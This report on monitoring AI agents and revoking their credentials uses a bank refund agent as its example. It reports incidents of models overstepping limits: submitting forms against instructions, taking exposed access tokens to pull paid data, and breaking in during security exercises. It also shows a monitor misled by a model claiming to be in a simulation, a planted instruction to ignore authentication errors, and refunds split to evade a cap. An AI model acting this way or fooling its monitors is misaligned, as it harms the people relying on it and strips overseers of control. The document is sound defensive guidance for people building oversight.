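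Anthropic found the submission on 28 September, 72 days later, and told the police on 7 October. The police then found it in the site's records, labelled as spam and never forwarded to them. Both organisations had held a record of the submission since July, but nobody had looked at it. The police called the delay unacceptable.

The model's instructions forbade logging in and sharing personal information but not submitting forms, so a program that checked the run against those instructions would have passed it.

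The tip was one of several cases in Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), which describes their real-world impact as minimal. Some would have been hard to spot in any log. According to Search Engine Journal, Claude Mythos 5 took working access tokens from a settings file that a local government's property map sends to every browser, then queried the map's server directly for data that normally costs money. The server would have received valid tokens. In another evaluation, Haiku 4.5 had instructions to stop before submitting a form, but it submitted the form several times because it expected one more confirmation page. An auditor would need to know the instructions to see anything wrong with those submissions.

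The break-ins during security exercises also went unnoticed for months. The earliest of the three that Anthropic disclosed in July dated from April, and the review that found them began on 23 July. Fortune (2026) reported that none of the affected organisations had detected the intrusions before Anthropic contacted them. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (Anthropic, 2026) says that the company monitored some high-risk evaluations, including in real time, but generally ran automated reviews on only a sample of the transcripts afterwards.

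### Sampling, rules and model review

Random sampling catches common problems but often misses rare ones. If the refund agent works around the clock, it handles 1,440 complaints a day. Staff who check a random 5% will read 72 of them, which takes about three and a half hours at three minutes each. If the agent makes 40 wrong payments that day, the chance that staff see at least one is 1 − 0.95⁴⁰, or about 87%. If it makes only one, which may be all that a thief or the author of a planted instruction needs, the chance is 5%.

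Rules can check every event with very little computation. For the refund agent, a program could flag any payment over $200 without an approval, any payment to an account that doesn't belong to the customer who complained, and any unusually busy hour. Rules miss whatever their authors didn't think of, as with the form submissions, and broad rules flag far too much. When Anthropic widened its search for break-ins to roughly 481 million transcripts, the first stage looked for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses. It flagged 9.2 million transcripts, about 2%, but the incidents involved only seven runs.

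Claude then reviewed the 9.2 million. It found the four known incidents again and no others as serious. A model can judge context, which a rule can't, and no team of people could have read that much. But any reviewer can only find what is in the records it receives. Anthropic's earlier search of about 141,000 transcripts had missed a batch with internet access. Staff found that batch, which contained the fourth incident, in August while collecting material for an outside investigator.

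A model reviewer can also be misled by the agent's excuses. Anthropic tested two monitors on the three incidents it had studied in depth. One reviews runs afterwards, and the other, Claude Code's auto mode, checks each action before it happens.

| Model in the incident | Review afterwards | Auto mode |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Flagged about 1% of actions, or about 50% with the model's reasoning removed | Would have blocked 66% of actions |
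| Claude Opus 4.7 | Flagged about 50% of actions during the attack | Would have blocked 55% |
| Internal research model | Caught, probably only because the model wrote about the harm it had caused | Would have blocked 7% |

The reviewing model concluded that nothing real was at stake because Mythos 5 had repeatedly stated that it was in a simulation. Reviewers should still sometimes see an agent's reasoning, since the internal model's reasoning revealed the attack. The bank could have a model review each run twice, once with the reasoning and once without, and pass on a flag from either review. This would roughly double the cost of review, which seems worth it for an agent that handles money.

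The people who review the flags also make mistakes. In a different setting, Anthropic found that human reviewers checking training tasks for flaws had dismissed some valid flags as false alarms, which left flawed tasks in use for longer. Reviewers who see mostly false alarms will probably start to assume that the next flag is false too. The bank should therefore count how many of each rule's flags turn out to be right, and drop or narrow the rules that are rarely right.

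Speed matters as much as accuracy in monitoring. OpenAI's new monitoring is designed to alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity and to pause the model automatically if they can't resolve the alert in that time, according to Fortune (2026). In half an hour the refund agent could pay 30 refunds, worth up to $6,000. Anthropic's newer monitor for its test environments blocks an attempted escape before the tool call runs, ends the task and alerts a person. The bank should do the same when the agent tries to break one of the bank's clearest rules, so that a payment to the wrong account never leaves the gateway. Unusual wording can wait for the overnight review.

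Someone also has to notice when a check is off. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a setting that disabled both the blocking of dangerous requests on Anthropic's human feedback platforms and the logging of flagged traffic. From May 2025 to April 2026, the only way to find those requests would have been to go back to the raw conversations. At the bank, blocking and logging should have separate switches, and turning off either one should record an event that names the person who did it.

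A sensible arrangement for the refund agent is to run the rules on every event and model review on every run, and to have staff read a small random sample of the runs that neither flagged. The sample won't catch much, but it lets the bank estimate what the rules and the model miss. The bank can also test its monitors on recorded runs, as Anthropic did, by altering a few runs to include a wrong payment and counting how many of those the monitors find.

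### Logging duties under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act makes some of this compulsory for high-risk systems. Article 12, as adopted in 2024, requires automatic logging that covers the system's whole lifetime and helps people identify risks and monitor the system in use. Bindschaedler and colleagues note that the article does not require blockchains or cryptographic protection against tampering.

Article 19 requires providers, who develop a system or sell it under their own name, to keep the automatically generated logs under their control. Article 26 requires the same of deployers, who use the system. Both must keep the logs for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law provides otherwise. Deployers must also monitor the system's operation, so a bank could not comply simply by storing logs. A bank that built its own high-risk agent would usually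 be both provider and deployer. Financial institutions subject to EU rules on internal governance keep these logs as part of the records that financial law already requires.

These duties were due to start in August 2026 for most high-risk systems, but the postponement of Article 12 also covers Articles 19 and 26. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that the amending regulation took effect on 27 July, less than a week before the old deadline. Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026) confirms that the new dates, in December 2027 and August 2028, apply to both providers and deployers.

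The Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) advises companies not to expect another extension, because the new dates are fixed and don't depend on when technical standards are ready. It also describes a transitional rule under which a high-risk system on the market before the relevant date falls under the Act only if its design changes significantly afterwards. Agents may not stay exempt for long, since developers often replace their models and tools, but it is unclear which of those changes would count as significant.

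The refund agent is probably not high-risk, because the Act's list of high-risk uses covers areas such as recruitment, credit scoring and insurance pricing. An agent that decided who gets a loan probably would be high-risk.

Six months is a short time to keep an agent's log. The fourth of Anthropic's incidents happened in January 2026 and came to light in August, so a company that deleted its logs after six months would have destroyed the evidence before anyone knew to look for it. The bank already has to keep the refund agent's payment records for years, but it should preferably also keep the text of the complaints and the model's reasoning for at least a year.

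## Issuing credentials that can be revoked

Bank staff may learn from the log that their refund agent has gone wrong, but how fast they can cut it off depends mostly on how the bank issued the agent's credentials. If the agent shares a login with five other programs, staff have to find out what else will break before revoking it. If nobody has listed the systems that accept the credential, staff have to look for them while the agent keeps issuing refunds. These delays can easily add up to hours, and by then it is too late to redesign the credentials.

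### One identity per agent

According to Zitadel's *AI Agent Identity*, the most common way to give an agent access is to paste in an employee's personal access token, a key to that employee's account. Zitadel, which sells identity software, gives no figures, but this method is certainly the least work. With the token, the agent can often do everything the employee can, under the employee's name. A service account, an account for software, is an improvement only if a single agent uses it, for the same reason that agents shouldn't share an API key.

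*Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a paper for the OpenID Foundation, an online identity standards body, describes an agent's use of a borrowed login as impersonation and recommends delegation instead. Under delegation, the token names both the person who gave permission and the agent that uses it. If a clerk asks an agent to handle one complaint, the bank can later withdraw the agent's permission without locking out the clerk. The refund agent works on the bank's authority, so the bank should record which manager granted that authority, for what purpose and until when.

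Software support for delegation is still patchy. Zitadel's product can issue tokens that name both the user and the agent, but the company acknowledges that the product logs the exchange as "User impersonated".

A separate identity also lets the bank remove the agent completely. South distinguishes revoking a credential from removing the identity behind it, because a revoked agent may still be registered with other systems. Disabling the refund agent's identity at the authorization server also stops the agent from using its client secret to replace a revoked token. If the bank runs several copies of the agent, each should have its own token under the shared identity, so staff can stop one copy or all of them.

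### Narrow permissions

Somebody has to write down the agent's permissions precisely before software can enforce them. For example, the agent could be allowed to read complaints in the refund queue, check them against the policy, and pay up to $200 to the account of the customer who complained, whereas "handles refunds" would be too vague.

Limits like these can get lost when a system turns them into a credential. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) gives an example in which a user lets an agent send one summary to Alice, but the system issues a general permission to send mail. The mail service would deliver the summary to Bob even though it checks the credential correctly. The bank would make the same mistake if the refund agent's token specified only "payments up to $200", because the payment service would then pay a stranger. If the token can't name the recipient,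 the gateway has to check who is being paid.

Some services don't offer narrow enough permissions. Zitadel points out that Google Drive has no permission for "these three folders". A company can give the agent its own Google account and share only those folders with it, or put a program the company controls between the agent and Drive.

Zhou and Zhang also argue that the permissions an agent needs depend on how it does the task. To confirm that the bank charged a fee twice, the refund agent could read the customer's whole account history or just a list of recent fees. If the bank builds a tool that returns the whole account history, even the narrowest permission for that tool exposes far more data than the task requires.

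A credential with narrow permissions is easier to decide to revoke, because revoking it stops less of the agent's work. For example, if the payment service requires its own token, staff can revoke that token on suspicion alone while the agent continues sorting complaints.

### An inventory of credentials

The bank needs a list that links each credential to an agent, the person responsible for that agent, and every system that accepts the credential. For the refund agent, whose owner is the manager of the refunds team, the list might begin like this.

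| Credential | Systems that accept it | Who can revoke it | What stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hourly access token | Complaint system, policy service, payment service | Identity team | All three tools, until the agent gets a new token |
| Client secret | Authorization server | Identity team | New access tokens |
| Key for the language model | The model's provider | Platform team | The agent's loop, because the harness can't call the model |

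The model key is easy to forget because it doesn't give access to any of the bank's systems. If all the bank's agents share one, revoking it stops them all.

The list should also include the credentials of the agent's tools. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) proposes limits on an agent's total authority. Its most demanding assumption is that the agent can act only through the system that issues its permissions. A tool breaks this assumption if it has its own password or keeps old tokens. For example, the complaint tool might log in to a database with a password that still works after the bank has revoked the agent's token.

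Some tools don't require a credential. *Delegation Without Trust* (Dantuluri and Sundi, 2026) cites a survey of 7,973 remote Model Context Protocol servers, over 40% of which offered tools without authentication. Revoking credentials can't cut an agent off from such a tool, so the bank would have to block the network route.

Staff can use the token identifier in each event to trace a suspicious payment to the right row of the inventory. The event format that Zitadel is designing also identifies the agent, the person who granted its authority, and the grant itself. The grant's identifier is especially useful in an emergency because one grant may have produced dozens of tokens. The payment service should record the same identifiers, since the authorization server records which tokens it issued but not what the agent did with them.

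### Keeping secrets out of the agent's reach

An agent can't leak a secret it never receives. Anthropic uses two patterns to keep credentials away from the sandbox where Claude's code runs.

One approach is to tie access to a particular resource. When Anthropic's software sets up a sandbox for a programming task, it uses a code repository's access token to copy the code and connect the copy to the original. Claude can then fetch and send changes without handling the token. A bank that adopts this approach should check where the token is stored, because Git, the usual program for managing code, may save it in a plain text file that the agent can read.

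The other pattern keeps credentials in a vault behind a proxy. The agent calls the proxy with a token that only identifies the session. The proxy looks up the real credential and uses it to call the outside service. The refund agent's gateway does the same job.

Anthropic's *Authenticate with vaults* describes a variation for programs that expect a key in their environment. The program gets a placeholder, and Anthropic substitutes the real key as the request leaves the sandbox. The customer can restrict the substitution to named hosts and to the request's headers. Limiting it to headers is safer because the agent often writes the body.

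Giving programs a placeholder instead of the real key breaks any program that uses the key in a calculation, such as signing a request, because it signs with the placeholder. This method also protects only outgoing requests. If a program exchanges its key for a session token, the new token arrives in the sandbox unhidden. The refund agent's hourly login is this kind of exchange, so the gateway should perform it instead of the harness.

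A simpler alternative is to let the agent hold its own narrowly scoped token. Anthropic considers this a weak protection by itself. Whoever chooses the scope has to assume that the model can't do much harm within it, and that assumption becomes less safe as models improve. A token that allows payments of up to $200 looks harmless if the agent handles one complaint at a time. A more capable agent might realise that it can split a $900 refund into five payments of $180, or that another system accepts the same token.

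This is a good argument for hiding tokens in a vault, which prevents theft, but the agent still needs narrow permissions. It can request those five payments through the gateway without ever seeing its token, and only a limit on the total per complaint will stop it.

### One place to cut access, and one place to fail

Once every call goes through a proxy, the bank can cut the agent off at the proxy without contacting each service. In Anthropic's system, running sessions periodically look up their credentials again, so removing one from the vault takes effect without a restart. Staff should archive the credential rather than delete it, because archiving erases the secret but keeps a record. They should also revoke it at the service that issued it, or a thief who copied it before it went into the vault can keep using it.

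*Sovereign Execution Broker* (2026) goes further by giving agents no lasting credentials. A central program creates a short-lived credential for each approved action, unless the bank has withdrawn the approval. A credential already created on Amazon's cloud can last for 900 seconds, but it is restricted to the approved action, so a thief couldn't do much else with it.

The drawback is that everything now depends on the gateway. If the refund agent's gateway is down for an hour, about 60 customers wait longer for their refunds, which is tolerable. An outage would be much worse for an agent that checks card payments for fraud. The bank can run several copies of the gateway, but then a revocation has to reach all of them.

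An intruder who takes over the proxy can use every credential behind it, but breaking in isn't always necessary. An earlier version of Anthropic's *Authenticate with vaults* warned that anyone with an API key for a workspace, which holds a customer's agents and vaults, could use those vaults in a new session. The bank should therefore put agents that move money in a separate workspace and give very few people a key to it.

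### Giving a sub-agent less authority

Suppose the bank lets the refund agent pass long attachments to a sub-agent that summarises them. The sub-agent needs access to one complaint for a few minutes, so its token should allow much less than the refund agent's.

| | Refund agent's token | Sub-agent's token |
|---|---|---|
| Reading | All complaints in the refund queue | Complaint 4417 |
| Paying | Up to $200 per refund | Nothing |
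| Lifetime | One hour | Five minutes |
| Further delegation | To one level of sub-agents | None |

Dantuluri and Sundi examined three popular frameworks for building agents, LangGraph, CrewAI and AutoGen, and found that none of them narrowed a sub-agent's authority unless the developer added code to do so. In Anthropic's service, every agent in a session can use the credentials in that session's vaults if it is set up to use the matching server. The bank should therefore set up only the refund agent to use the payment server.

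Dantuluri and Sundi also simulated 2,000 cases in which an attacker took over a sub-agent. The sub-agent could carry out all 8,100 actions in the simulated company with a copy of its parent's token, but only 1.5 on average with a narrowed token. The ratio between these numbers means little, because the researchers work for a company that sells such controls and they chose the size of the simulated company. Their finding that the damage stayed within the sub-agent's task, however large the simulated company was, is more useful.

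Narrowing a sub-agent's permissions doesn't prevent misuse within the task. *DelegateGuard* (2026) proves that a system that checks only permissions, and not the content or amount of data, can't stop leaks through a channel the agent is allowed to use. For example, a sub-agent that may e-mail the customer can include another customer's details in the message.

### Why tokens narrowed offline are hard to recall

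South describes two ways to create the narrower token. In an online exchange, the parent gets it from the authorization server. This takes an extra request, but the server records every token and can refuse to issue more.

Token formats such as Macaroons and Biscuits let the parent narrow a token offline. The parent adds a restriction that nobody further down can remove, and the receiving service checks the whole chain. In an example from *AIP* (Prakash, 2026), a person's system gives an agent a budget of $5.00, the agent passes on $0.50 to a research agent, and the research agent passes on $0.10 to a temporary helper. None of them has to contact the issuer, which is convenient when the agents belong to different companies.

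It also means that the issuer may not know that the helper's token exists. If the person withdraws the $5.00, the service about to accept the $0.10 does not automatically find out. South calls revocation in such systems "largely unsolved". Subramanian and Sengupta (2026), in *Crypto-bound identity-verified capability tokens for coordinating distributed AI agents*, say that revocation is extremely hard or even impossible if services check tokens purely offline. Prakash's design mostly avoids the problem by using tokens that last less than an hour. The design rejected all 600 attacks in Prakash's tests, but none of them used a revoked token.

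The usual remedy gives up some of the independence. Under *AgentCap* (2026), the service rechecks every token in the chain for revocation each time. Subramanian and Sengupta consider the extra delay acceptable in most cases because agents nearly always have a network connection.

Online exchange can also be unsafe. Zitadel notes that the OAuth standard for it doesn't link the new token to the old one, so revoking the parent agent's token may leave the sub-agent's token valid. The bank should store each grant as a record on the authorization server and have the server check that record whenever an agent renews or exchanges a token. Revoking the grant then blocks the parent and all its sub-agents the next time they try to do either.

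Even this does not stop work that no longer depends on a token, such as payments already in the payment service's queue. *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (2026) warns that a long-running job started with a token may also never check that token again.

For the refund agent, online exchange is clearly the better choice, because all its systems belong to the bank or work closely with it.

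### Capping the number of operations

Since nobody can guarantee that a revocation arrives in time, South proposes limiting how many operations a credential allows. Parakhin, an engineer at the identity company Okta, proves the resulting limit in *The Bureaucracy of Speed* (2026). If a credential allows n operations and the agent has used k of them when the bank revokes it, the agent can perform at most n − k more, however fast it works. It then has to ask for a new credential, and the authorization server refuses.

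Suppose a refund agent's token allows 50 refunds of at most $100 each, and a person handles larger refunds. A thief who copies a new token can take at most 50 × $100 = $5,000, no matter how late the token is revoked. Without these limits, a thief who paid out $200 every second for an hour could take $720,000.

The limit is weaker if the agent itself is misbehaving, because it can renew its token. If nobody notices for a day, the agent will renew about 29 times and could pay out $144,000 in 1,440 refunds. The $5,000 limit then applies only to refunds after the revocation order. To limit the total loss to $5,000, the bank would have to require a person's approval for each renewal, roughly every 50 minutes. A reasonable compromise is to renew automatically during the day if the monitoring rules have flagged nothing, and to let refunds wait overnight once they reach the cap.

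In Parakhin's simulation of a fast agent, a credential capped at 50 operations allowed 50 after revocation, compared with 6,000 for one that expired after a fixed time. In a slower payments scenario with ten agents, capped credentials allowed 32 on average and expiring ones 30. The simulation mostly confirms the arithmetic. At its usual 60 refunds an hour, the refund agent would gain little from a cap of 50 over an hourly token, so the cap is useful mainly when requests rise far above their usual rate.

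The payment service must count refunds itself, because a thief could bypass a counter in the gateway. The authorization server must also allow only one valid capped token at a time, since ten tokens capped at 50 refunds each would allow 500.

Sub-agents need a shared counter too, like the two agents with one budget in Sterling's example. Prakash's budgets cap only individual tokens, so an agent with $5.00 could give $0.50 to each of 20 sub-agents, which could spend $10.00 between them. Zhou and Zhang recommend that each agent reserve part of the shared limit before it acts, with the check and the reservation in one indivisible step. If a payment's outcome is unknown, its amount stays reserved until someone finds out what happened.

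For payments, the bank could cap the total directly at $5,000 and allow refunds of up to $200 again. A cap on the number of operations is more useful for those without a dollar amount, such as reading customer records. But neither kind of cap helps much when one operation can do serious harm, such as e-mailing a file of account numbers. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* recommends separate approval for each use of authority that can cause irreversible harm.

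### What each choice costs

| Choice | Delay | Administration | Work it may break |
|---|---|---|---|
| One identity per agent | None | Creating and removing accounts | Older systems that recognise only employees |
| Narrow permissions | Very little | Rewriting them when the job changes | Legitimate tasks that nobody foresaw |
| Inventory | None | Constant upkeep | None |
| Vault and proxy | One extra step per call | Running a service that must stay up | Programs that sign requests, and every agent if the proxy fails |
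| Online narrowing | One request per delegation | Linking each new token to its grant | Delegation, if the authorization server is down |
| Offline narrowing | Very little | Little at first, much more when revoking | Services that can't read the token format |
| Caps | One renewal per 50 operations | Keeping a shared counter | Refunds on unusually busy days |

Delay is rarely a good reason to skip any of these. Dantuluri and Sundi's permission check took about 2.6 microseconds. In Prakash's test with two live language models, creating and checking the tokens took about 2.4 milliseconds out of a total of 2.7 seconds. Both tests ran the checks on a single machine. A request to a distant authorization server would take longer, but the agent would still spend most of its time waiting for the model. Smaller caps add more delay because they require more frequent renewals. Parakhin estimates that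 2% of operations involve a renewal with a cap of 50, and 10% with a cap of 10.

Administration is the larger burden, and the inventory will probably be the first thing to fall out of date, because nothing visibly breaks when it does. The bank can reduce the work by having the authorization server refuse to issue a credential until someone has entered its owner and the systems that will accept it.

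Broken work is the most dangerous drawback, because staff under pressure tend to fix it by granting broad access "for now". The bank should give such exceptions an expiry date and log them as risk waivers. South points out that older systems don't need an exception, because the gateway can exchange the agent's own token for the simple key they require.

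## Revoking a credential and how long it takes

After the bank gives the order to revoke a credential, the agent can keep using it until the last system stops accepting it. How much damage it can do follows from a simple sum:

actions after the fault = rate × (time to detect + time to decide + revocation window)

An agent that makes two calls a second can make 7,200 calls in a window of 3,600 seconds, the life of a typical access token. It can make 600 calls in a window of 300 seconds and 80 in a window of 40 seconds.

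Studies of revocation usually leave out part of this sum. *Heartbeat-Bound Hierarchical Credentials* (Deochake, 2026) adds detection time to the window, while *VERA* (Liu, Yu and Jiang, 2026) counts only the token's lifetime and the time a revocation takes to spread. Neither includes the time staff spend deciding, although Knight Capital's staff spent most of 45 minutes looking for the fault while the router kept trading.

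Suppose the refund agent starts paying $200 for every complaint. Staff notice after 30 minutes and take another 10 to decide.

| | One-hour token | Five-minute token | Check on every request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to detect and decide | 40 minutes | 40 minutes | 40 minutes |
| Revocation window, at worst | 60 minutes | 5 minutes | Almost none |
| Wrong refunds | 100 | 45 | 40 |
| Money paid out | $20,000 | $9,000 | $8,000 |

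Shortening the token's life to five minutes saves the bank $11,000. Removing the last five minutes would save only $1,000 more, whereas noticing the fault 15 minutes sooner would save $3,000. If a thief sent two requests a second, a limit on hourly refunds would expose the theft within a minute or so, and most of the loss would then occur during the revocation window.

### Letting tokens expire

The simplest way to revoke an access token is to stop renewing it and wait for it to expire. The authorization server refuses the agent's next request for a token, and the services that accept tokens need only a reasonably accurate clock to tell when the current one has expired. Until then, the agent keeps its access. With a one-hour token, that lasts at most an hour, and half an hour on average if the order to revoke comes at a random moment.

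Subramanian and Sengupta suggest five-minute tokens as one way to make revocation practical. The refund agent would then log in 288 times a day instead of 24, which is a trivial load. The main drawback is that the agent stops if it needs a new token while the authorization server is down. During a ten-minute outage, the chance of this is about one in six with one-hour tokens, but it is certain with five-minute tokens.

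Staff also have to revoke the refresh token or, for the refund agent, disable the client secret. They should do this before revoking the access token, because otherwise the agent can fetch a replacement between the two steps.

### OAuth's revocation request

*OAuth 2.0 Token Revocation* (Lodderstedt, Dronia and Scurtescu, 2013) defines the standard request for cancelling a token before it expires. The program that holds the token sends it, along with the program's login, to a dedicated address at the authorization server. The server checks the login, confirms that it issued the token to that program, invalidates the token and returns a success code.

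The standard requires servers to support revocation of refresh tokens but only recommends it for access tokens. A server that can revoke both should revoke the related access tokens whenever it revokes a refresh token. On other servers, the access tokens keep working until they expire, even after the refresh token is revoked.

The standard is mainly for revoking tokens after a user logs out or uninstalls an application, and Lodderstedt and colleagues state that it is not generally meant as a defence against theft. It would be hard for a bank to use in an emergency because the request must contain the token itself, and the refund agent's log rightly holds only the token's identifier. Staff would have to get the token from the vault or use the authorization server's own administration tools.

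The success code is also weak evidence that a token has been revoked, because the server returns the same code for a token it doesn't recognise. Staff who paste in the wrong string will still see a success code. If the server returns an "unavailable" error, staff must assume that the token still works and try again.

Even when revocation succeeds, it invalidates the token only at the authorization server. A payment service that checks signed tokens by itself won't detect this, and the standard leaves it to developers to connect the service to the authorization server.

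Revocations can also take time to spread between copies of the same system. On a support forum for Apigee, Google's API gateway, a user named Smith reported that revoked tokens sometimes kept working for about seven seconds. A reply attributed the delay to copying between database machines. At two calls a second, the delay would allow about 14 calls, though this is only one undated report.

Chen and Su (2026), in *OAuth 2.0 Agent Authorization Explicit Revocation*, propose a revocation request that names an agent instead of a token. The request also gives a reason and sets how many levels of sub-agents to include. It can also suspend the agent for a fixed time or remove only some of its permissions. In their example, the server replies that it has revoked one agent, three sub-agents and 15 tokens, lists any failures, and points to an entry in the audit log.

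A bank would find most of this useful, particularly the suspension, since staff will act sooner if they can easily undo it. But the draft was due to expire in October, and its security section is still blank. It also doesn't cover how a revocation would reach a service that only checks signatures.

### Asking the issuer on every request

A service can avoid this problem by checking each token it receives with the authorization server. *OAuth Introspection* (Richer, 2015) describes the standard way to do this. The service sends the token, and the server reports whether it is "active", which usually means that the server issued it, it has not expired or been revoked, and it is valid for that service. Once the server has registered a revocation, only requests that have already passed the check can still go through.

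Introspection adds a network request to each call and makes the service depend on the authorization server. The service's programmers decide whether it accepts or refuses tokens when it can't reach that server. Deochake objects that introspection fails open, meaning that services accept the tokens, but this is true only of services programmed that way. The bank should find out what its payment service does. If it fails open, an attacker can keep a revoked token working by taking the authorization server offline.

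Many services also cache the answers to save time, so a revoked credential can keep working until the cached answer expires. With a ten-minute cache, an agent that makes two calls a second can make 1,200 more calls after its credential is revoked. Delays add up when one cache fills from another. If the payment service keeps answers for ten minutes and gets them from a gateway that keeps them for five, it may act on an answer that is 15 minutes old. A sensible compromise is to allow cached answers for reading complaints and require a fresh check for every payment.

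The bank has to work out these delays for each system in its inventory of credentials, because the slowest one sets the window.

### Status lists

A status list lets a service check many tokens with one download. *Token Status List (TSL)* (Looker, Bastian and Bormann, 2026) describes a design in which the issuer gives each token a position in a long row of bits. The bit at that position is 0 if the token is valid and 1 if it is not. The issuer compresses, signs and publishes the row. When the payment service receives a token, it reads the token's position and looks up that bit in its copy of the list.

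At one bit per token, the statuses of a million tokens take up 125 KB before compression. With two bits, the issuer can also mark a token as suspended. The issuer doesn't learn which token the service is checking. This privacy matters more for people's identity documents than for a bank's own agents.

The window depends on how often services fetch a new list. Each list can carry a *ttl*, the time after which a newer version may be available, and an expiry time, after which nobody may rely on it. With a ttl of five minutes, the window can be almost ten minutes.

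Suppose the issuer signs a new list every five minutes, including one at 10:00:00, and the bank revokes a token one second later. The payment service fetches the list at 10:04:59, just before the next version comes out. If it keeps that copy for the full five minutes, it will accept the token until 10:09:59. Looker and colleagues recommend this way of caching because it spreads the load. For critical uses, they offer the alternative of counting the five minutes from when the issuer signed the list. The payment service would then fetch the new version at about 10:05. At two calls a second, this reduces the worst case from 1,200 calls to 600.

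If the status list becomes unreachable, services can keep using their old copy until it expires. A long expiry time lets the agent keep working through an outage, but it also gives someone who can block the download more time to use a revoked token. A service can also misread the list, because the bytes run from left to right while the bits inside each byte run from right to left. A program that reads the bits in the wrong order will read another token's status.

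The design is close to becoming a formal internet standard. In November it was with the editors who prepare such documents for publication.

### Pushed security events

The authorization server can notify services when something changes instead of waiting for them to query it. *OpenID Shared Signals Framework Specification 1.0* (Tulshibagwale, Cappalli et al., 2025) defines how one system sends security events to another. *OpenID Continuous Access Evaluation Profile 1.0* (CAEP; Cappalli and Tulshibagwale, 2025) defines what the events mean.

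The bank first sets up a stream of events from the authorization server to the payment service. When staff revoke the refund agent's session, the authorization server sends a signed "session revoked" event that identifies the session and can include the time and the reason. The payment service checks the signature, finds the session and ends it. Another event, "credential change", reports that somebody has created, changed, revoked or deleted a credential.

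CAEP explicitly covers "robotic users", but its list of credential types was clearly written with people in mind. The list includes passwords, PINs, certificates and security keys but not API keys or client secrets, so the bank and the payment service would have to agree on names for those themselves.

An event can arrive late or not at all. In CAEP's invented example, the server signs the event 168 seconds after the revocation, long enough for 336 calls at two a second. The event format allows such a delay, though nothing suggests that it is typical. If an event is lost, a service that relies only on events will accept the token until it expires, so the bank still needs short-lived tokens. The receiving service also decides how to respond to an event.

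The OpenID Foundation (2025) approved both specifications as final in September 2025. According to Biometric Update's *OpenID approves 3 standards for sharing real time digital identity security signals*, nine companies, including Google, IBM and Okta, showed working versions at a conference that year.

Support still varies between products. The OpenID Foundation's *CAEP Interoperability Profile* (2026) sets minimum requirements, but a product can comply without supporting every use case in the profile. The profile also isn't final, because its working group decided in September to change it and restart the review, according to the OpenID Foundation's *Public Review Period for Proposed OpenID CAEP Interoperability Profile Final Specification* (2026). A bank should therefore ask a supplier whether its product acts on "session revoked" events, since a general claim of CAEP support doesn't guarantee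 that it does.

### Revoking everything at once

In an emergency, staff may not know which tokens an agent holds. *Global Token Revocation* (Parecki, 2026) proposes a single request that tells the authorization server to revoke all of a named user's tokens. A security monitoring tool could send it without seeing any of the tokens. The server must revoke every refresh token and make the user log in again before it issues new ones. It should also invalidate the access tokens, but the draft makes this optional because it may be impossible for signed tokens.

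The server's success code means that revocation has begun. Parecki says it doesn't mean that revocation is complete, and suggests that the server could send a CAEP "session revoked" event when revocation finishes. This event is optional, so the bank should check that its server sends it before writing a procedure that depends on it.

Making the user log in again works well against a thief who has a person's tokens but not their password. It is much less effective against the refund agent, which logs in automatically, so the bank must disable the client secret before sending the request.

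Someone who stole the monitoring tool's credential could log out every user or stop every agent the bank runs. Parecki therefore recommends a credential that can only request revocations, and only for a limited set of users. The draft expired in August and has no formal standing, but its distinction between "begun" and "complete" revocations is worth copying in any system.

### Heartbeat-bound credentials

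Status lists and pushed events work only if news of the revocation reaches the service. Deochake, of the security company SentinelOne, proposes credentials for sub-agents that work only with a recent heartbeat, a short message that the parent agent signs regularly. Services reject any sub-agent that can't show one, so the bank can revoke all the sub-agents' credentials by stopping the parent.

When a parent creates a child, it derives a key for the child and issues a credential that ties the child's name to the parent's public heartbeat key. The services store that public key in advance. The parent divides time into numbered periods, with a recommended length of ten seconds. In each period, it signs a hash of its public key and the period's number and sends the result to its children in a 168-byte message.

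When a child makes a request, the service sends it a random number. The child signs this number together with its latest heartbeat and sends everything back. The service checks that the heartbeat is recent, that the parent signed it, that the child's credential belongs to this parent, and that the child's signature is correct. The service needs only its clock and the stored public key for these checks, so it can do them even when it can't reach the authorization server.

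The window has a fixed upper limit:

revocation window ≤ freshness limit + heartbeat interval + clock error

At the recommended setting, the freshness limit is 30 seconds and the interval is 10, so children can keep working for up to 40 seconds after their parent is stopped if the clocks agree. The interval is added to the limit because the service measures a heartbeat's age in whole periods. If the parent signs a heartbeat at 10:12:00 and the bank stops the parent one second later, the service accepts that heartbeat until it is more than three periods old, so the children can work until 10:12:40. Deochake measured a window of 39.2 seconds at this setting. If the service's clock ran 30 seconds slow, the maximum would rise to 70 seconds, while a fast clock would cause the service to reject children whose parent was still running.

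Deochake also tested the design with agents running on GPT-4o-mini, a small language model, at a faster setting with a limit of 20 seconds. In one test, five agents kept working after their parent stopped. With ordinary one-hour tokens, they made 175 more calls in the 44.7 seconds Deochake watched. At that rate, they would have made about 14,000 by the time the tokens expired. With heartbeats, they made 48 calls in 11.9 seconds and none after that.

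The largest live test had 49 agents in four levels: one at the top, then 3 coordinators, 15 workers and 30 sub-workers. After Deochake stopped the top agent, services were rejecting the other 48 within 16 seconds. A service has to check a signature for each level, so deeper hierarchies take slightly longer to verify. A separate stress test with three levels took 8.16 seconds, just over its 8-second limit. The excess is probably a measurement delay, but a bank that needs a firm limit should leave some margin.

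In another test, a planted instruction told an agent to ignore authentication errors and carry on. The agent kept trying, but all ten calls failed. Under a safeguard that relied on the agent's own software, 20 calls succeeded. This is a good demonstration that revocation should happen outside the agent, but checking with the issuer on every request would have blocked those calls just as well.

Deochake's headline figure, a revocation window 90 times shorter than with OAuth, comes from comparing 40 seconds with letting a one-hour token expire. Checking every request with the issuer gives a shorter window than heartbeats do, as long as the service can reach the issuer. Heartbeats are most valuable where the service often can't reach it.

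#### Stolen keys and network faults

Anyone who steals the parent's heartbeat key can sign heartbeats indefinitely. Stopping the parent then no longer revokes anything, and the bank has to tell every service to drop the public key. Deochake proposes keeping the key in secure hardware that never reveals it. The heartbeat key is computed from the parent's identity key, so both need this protection. Stealing only a child's key is less serious, because the thief's session ends along with the child's when the heartbeats stop.

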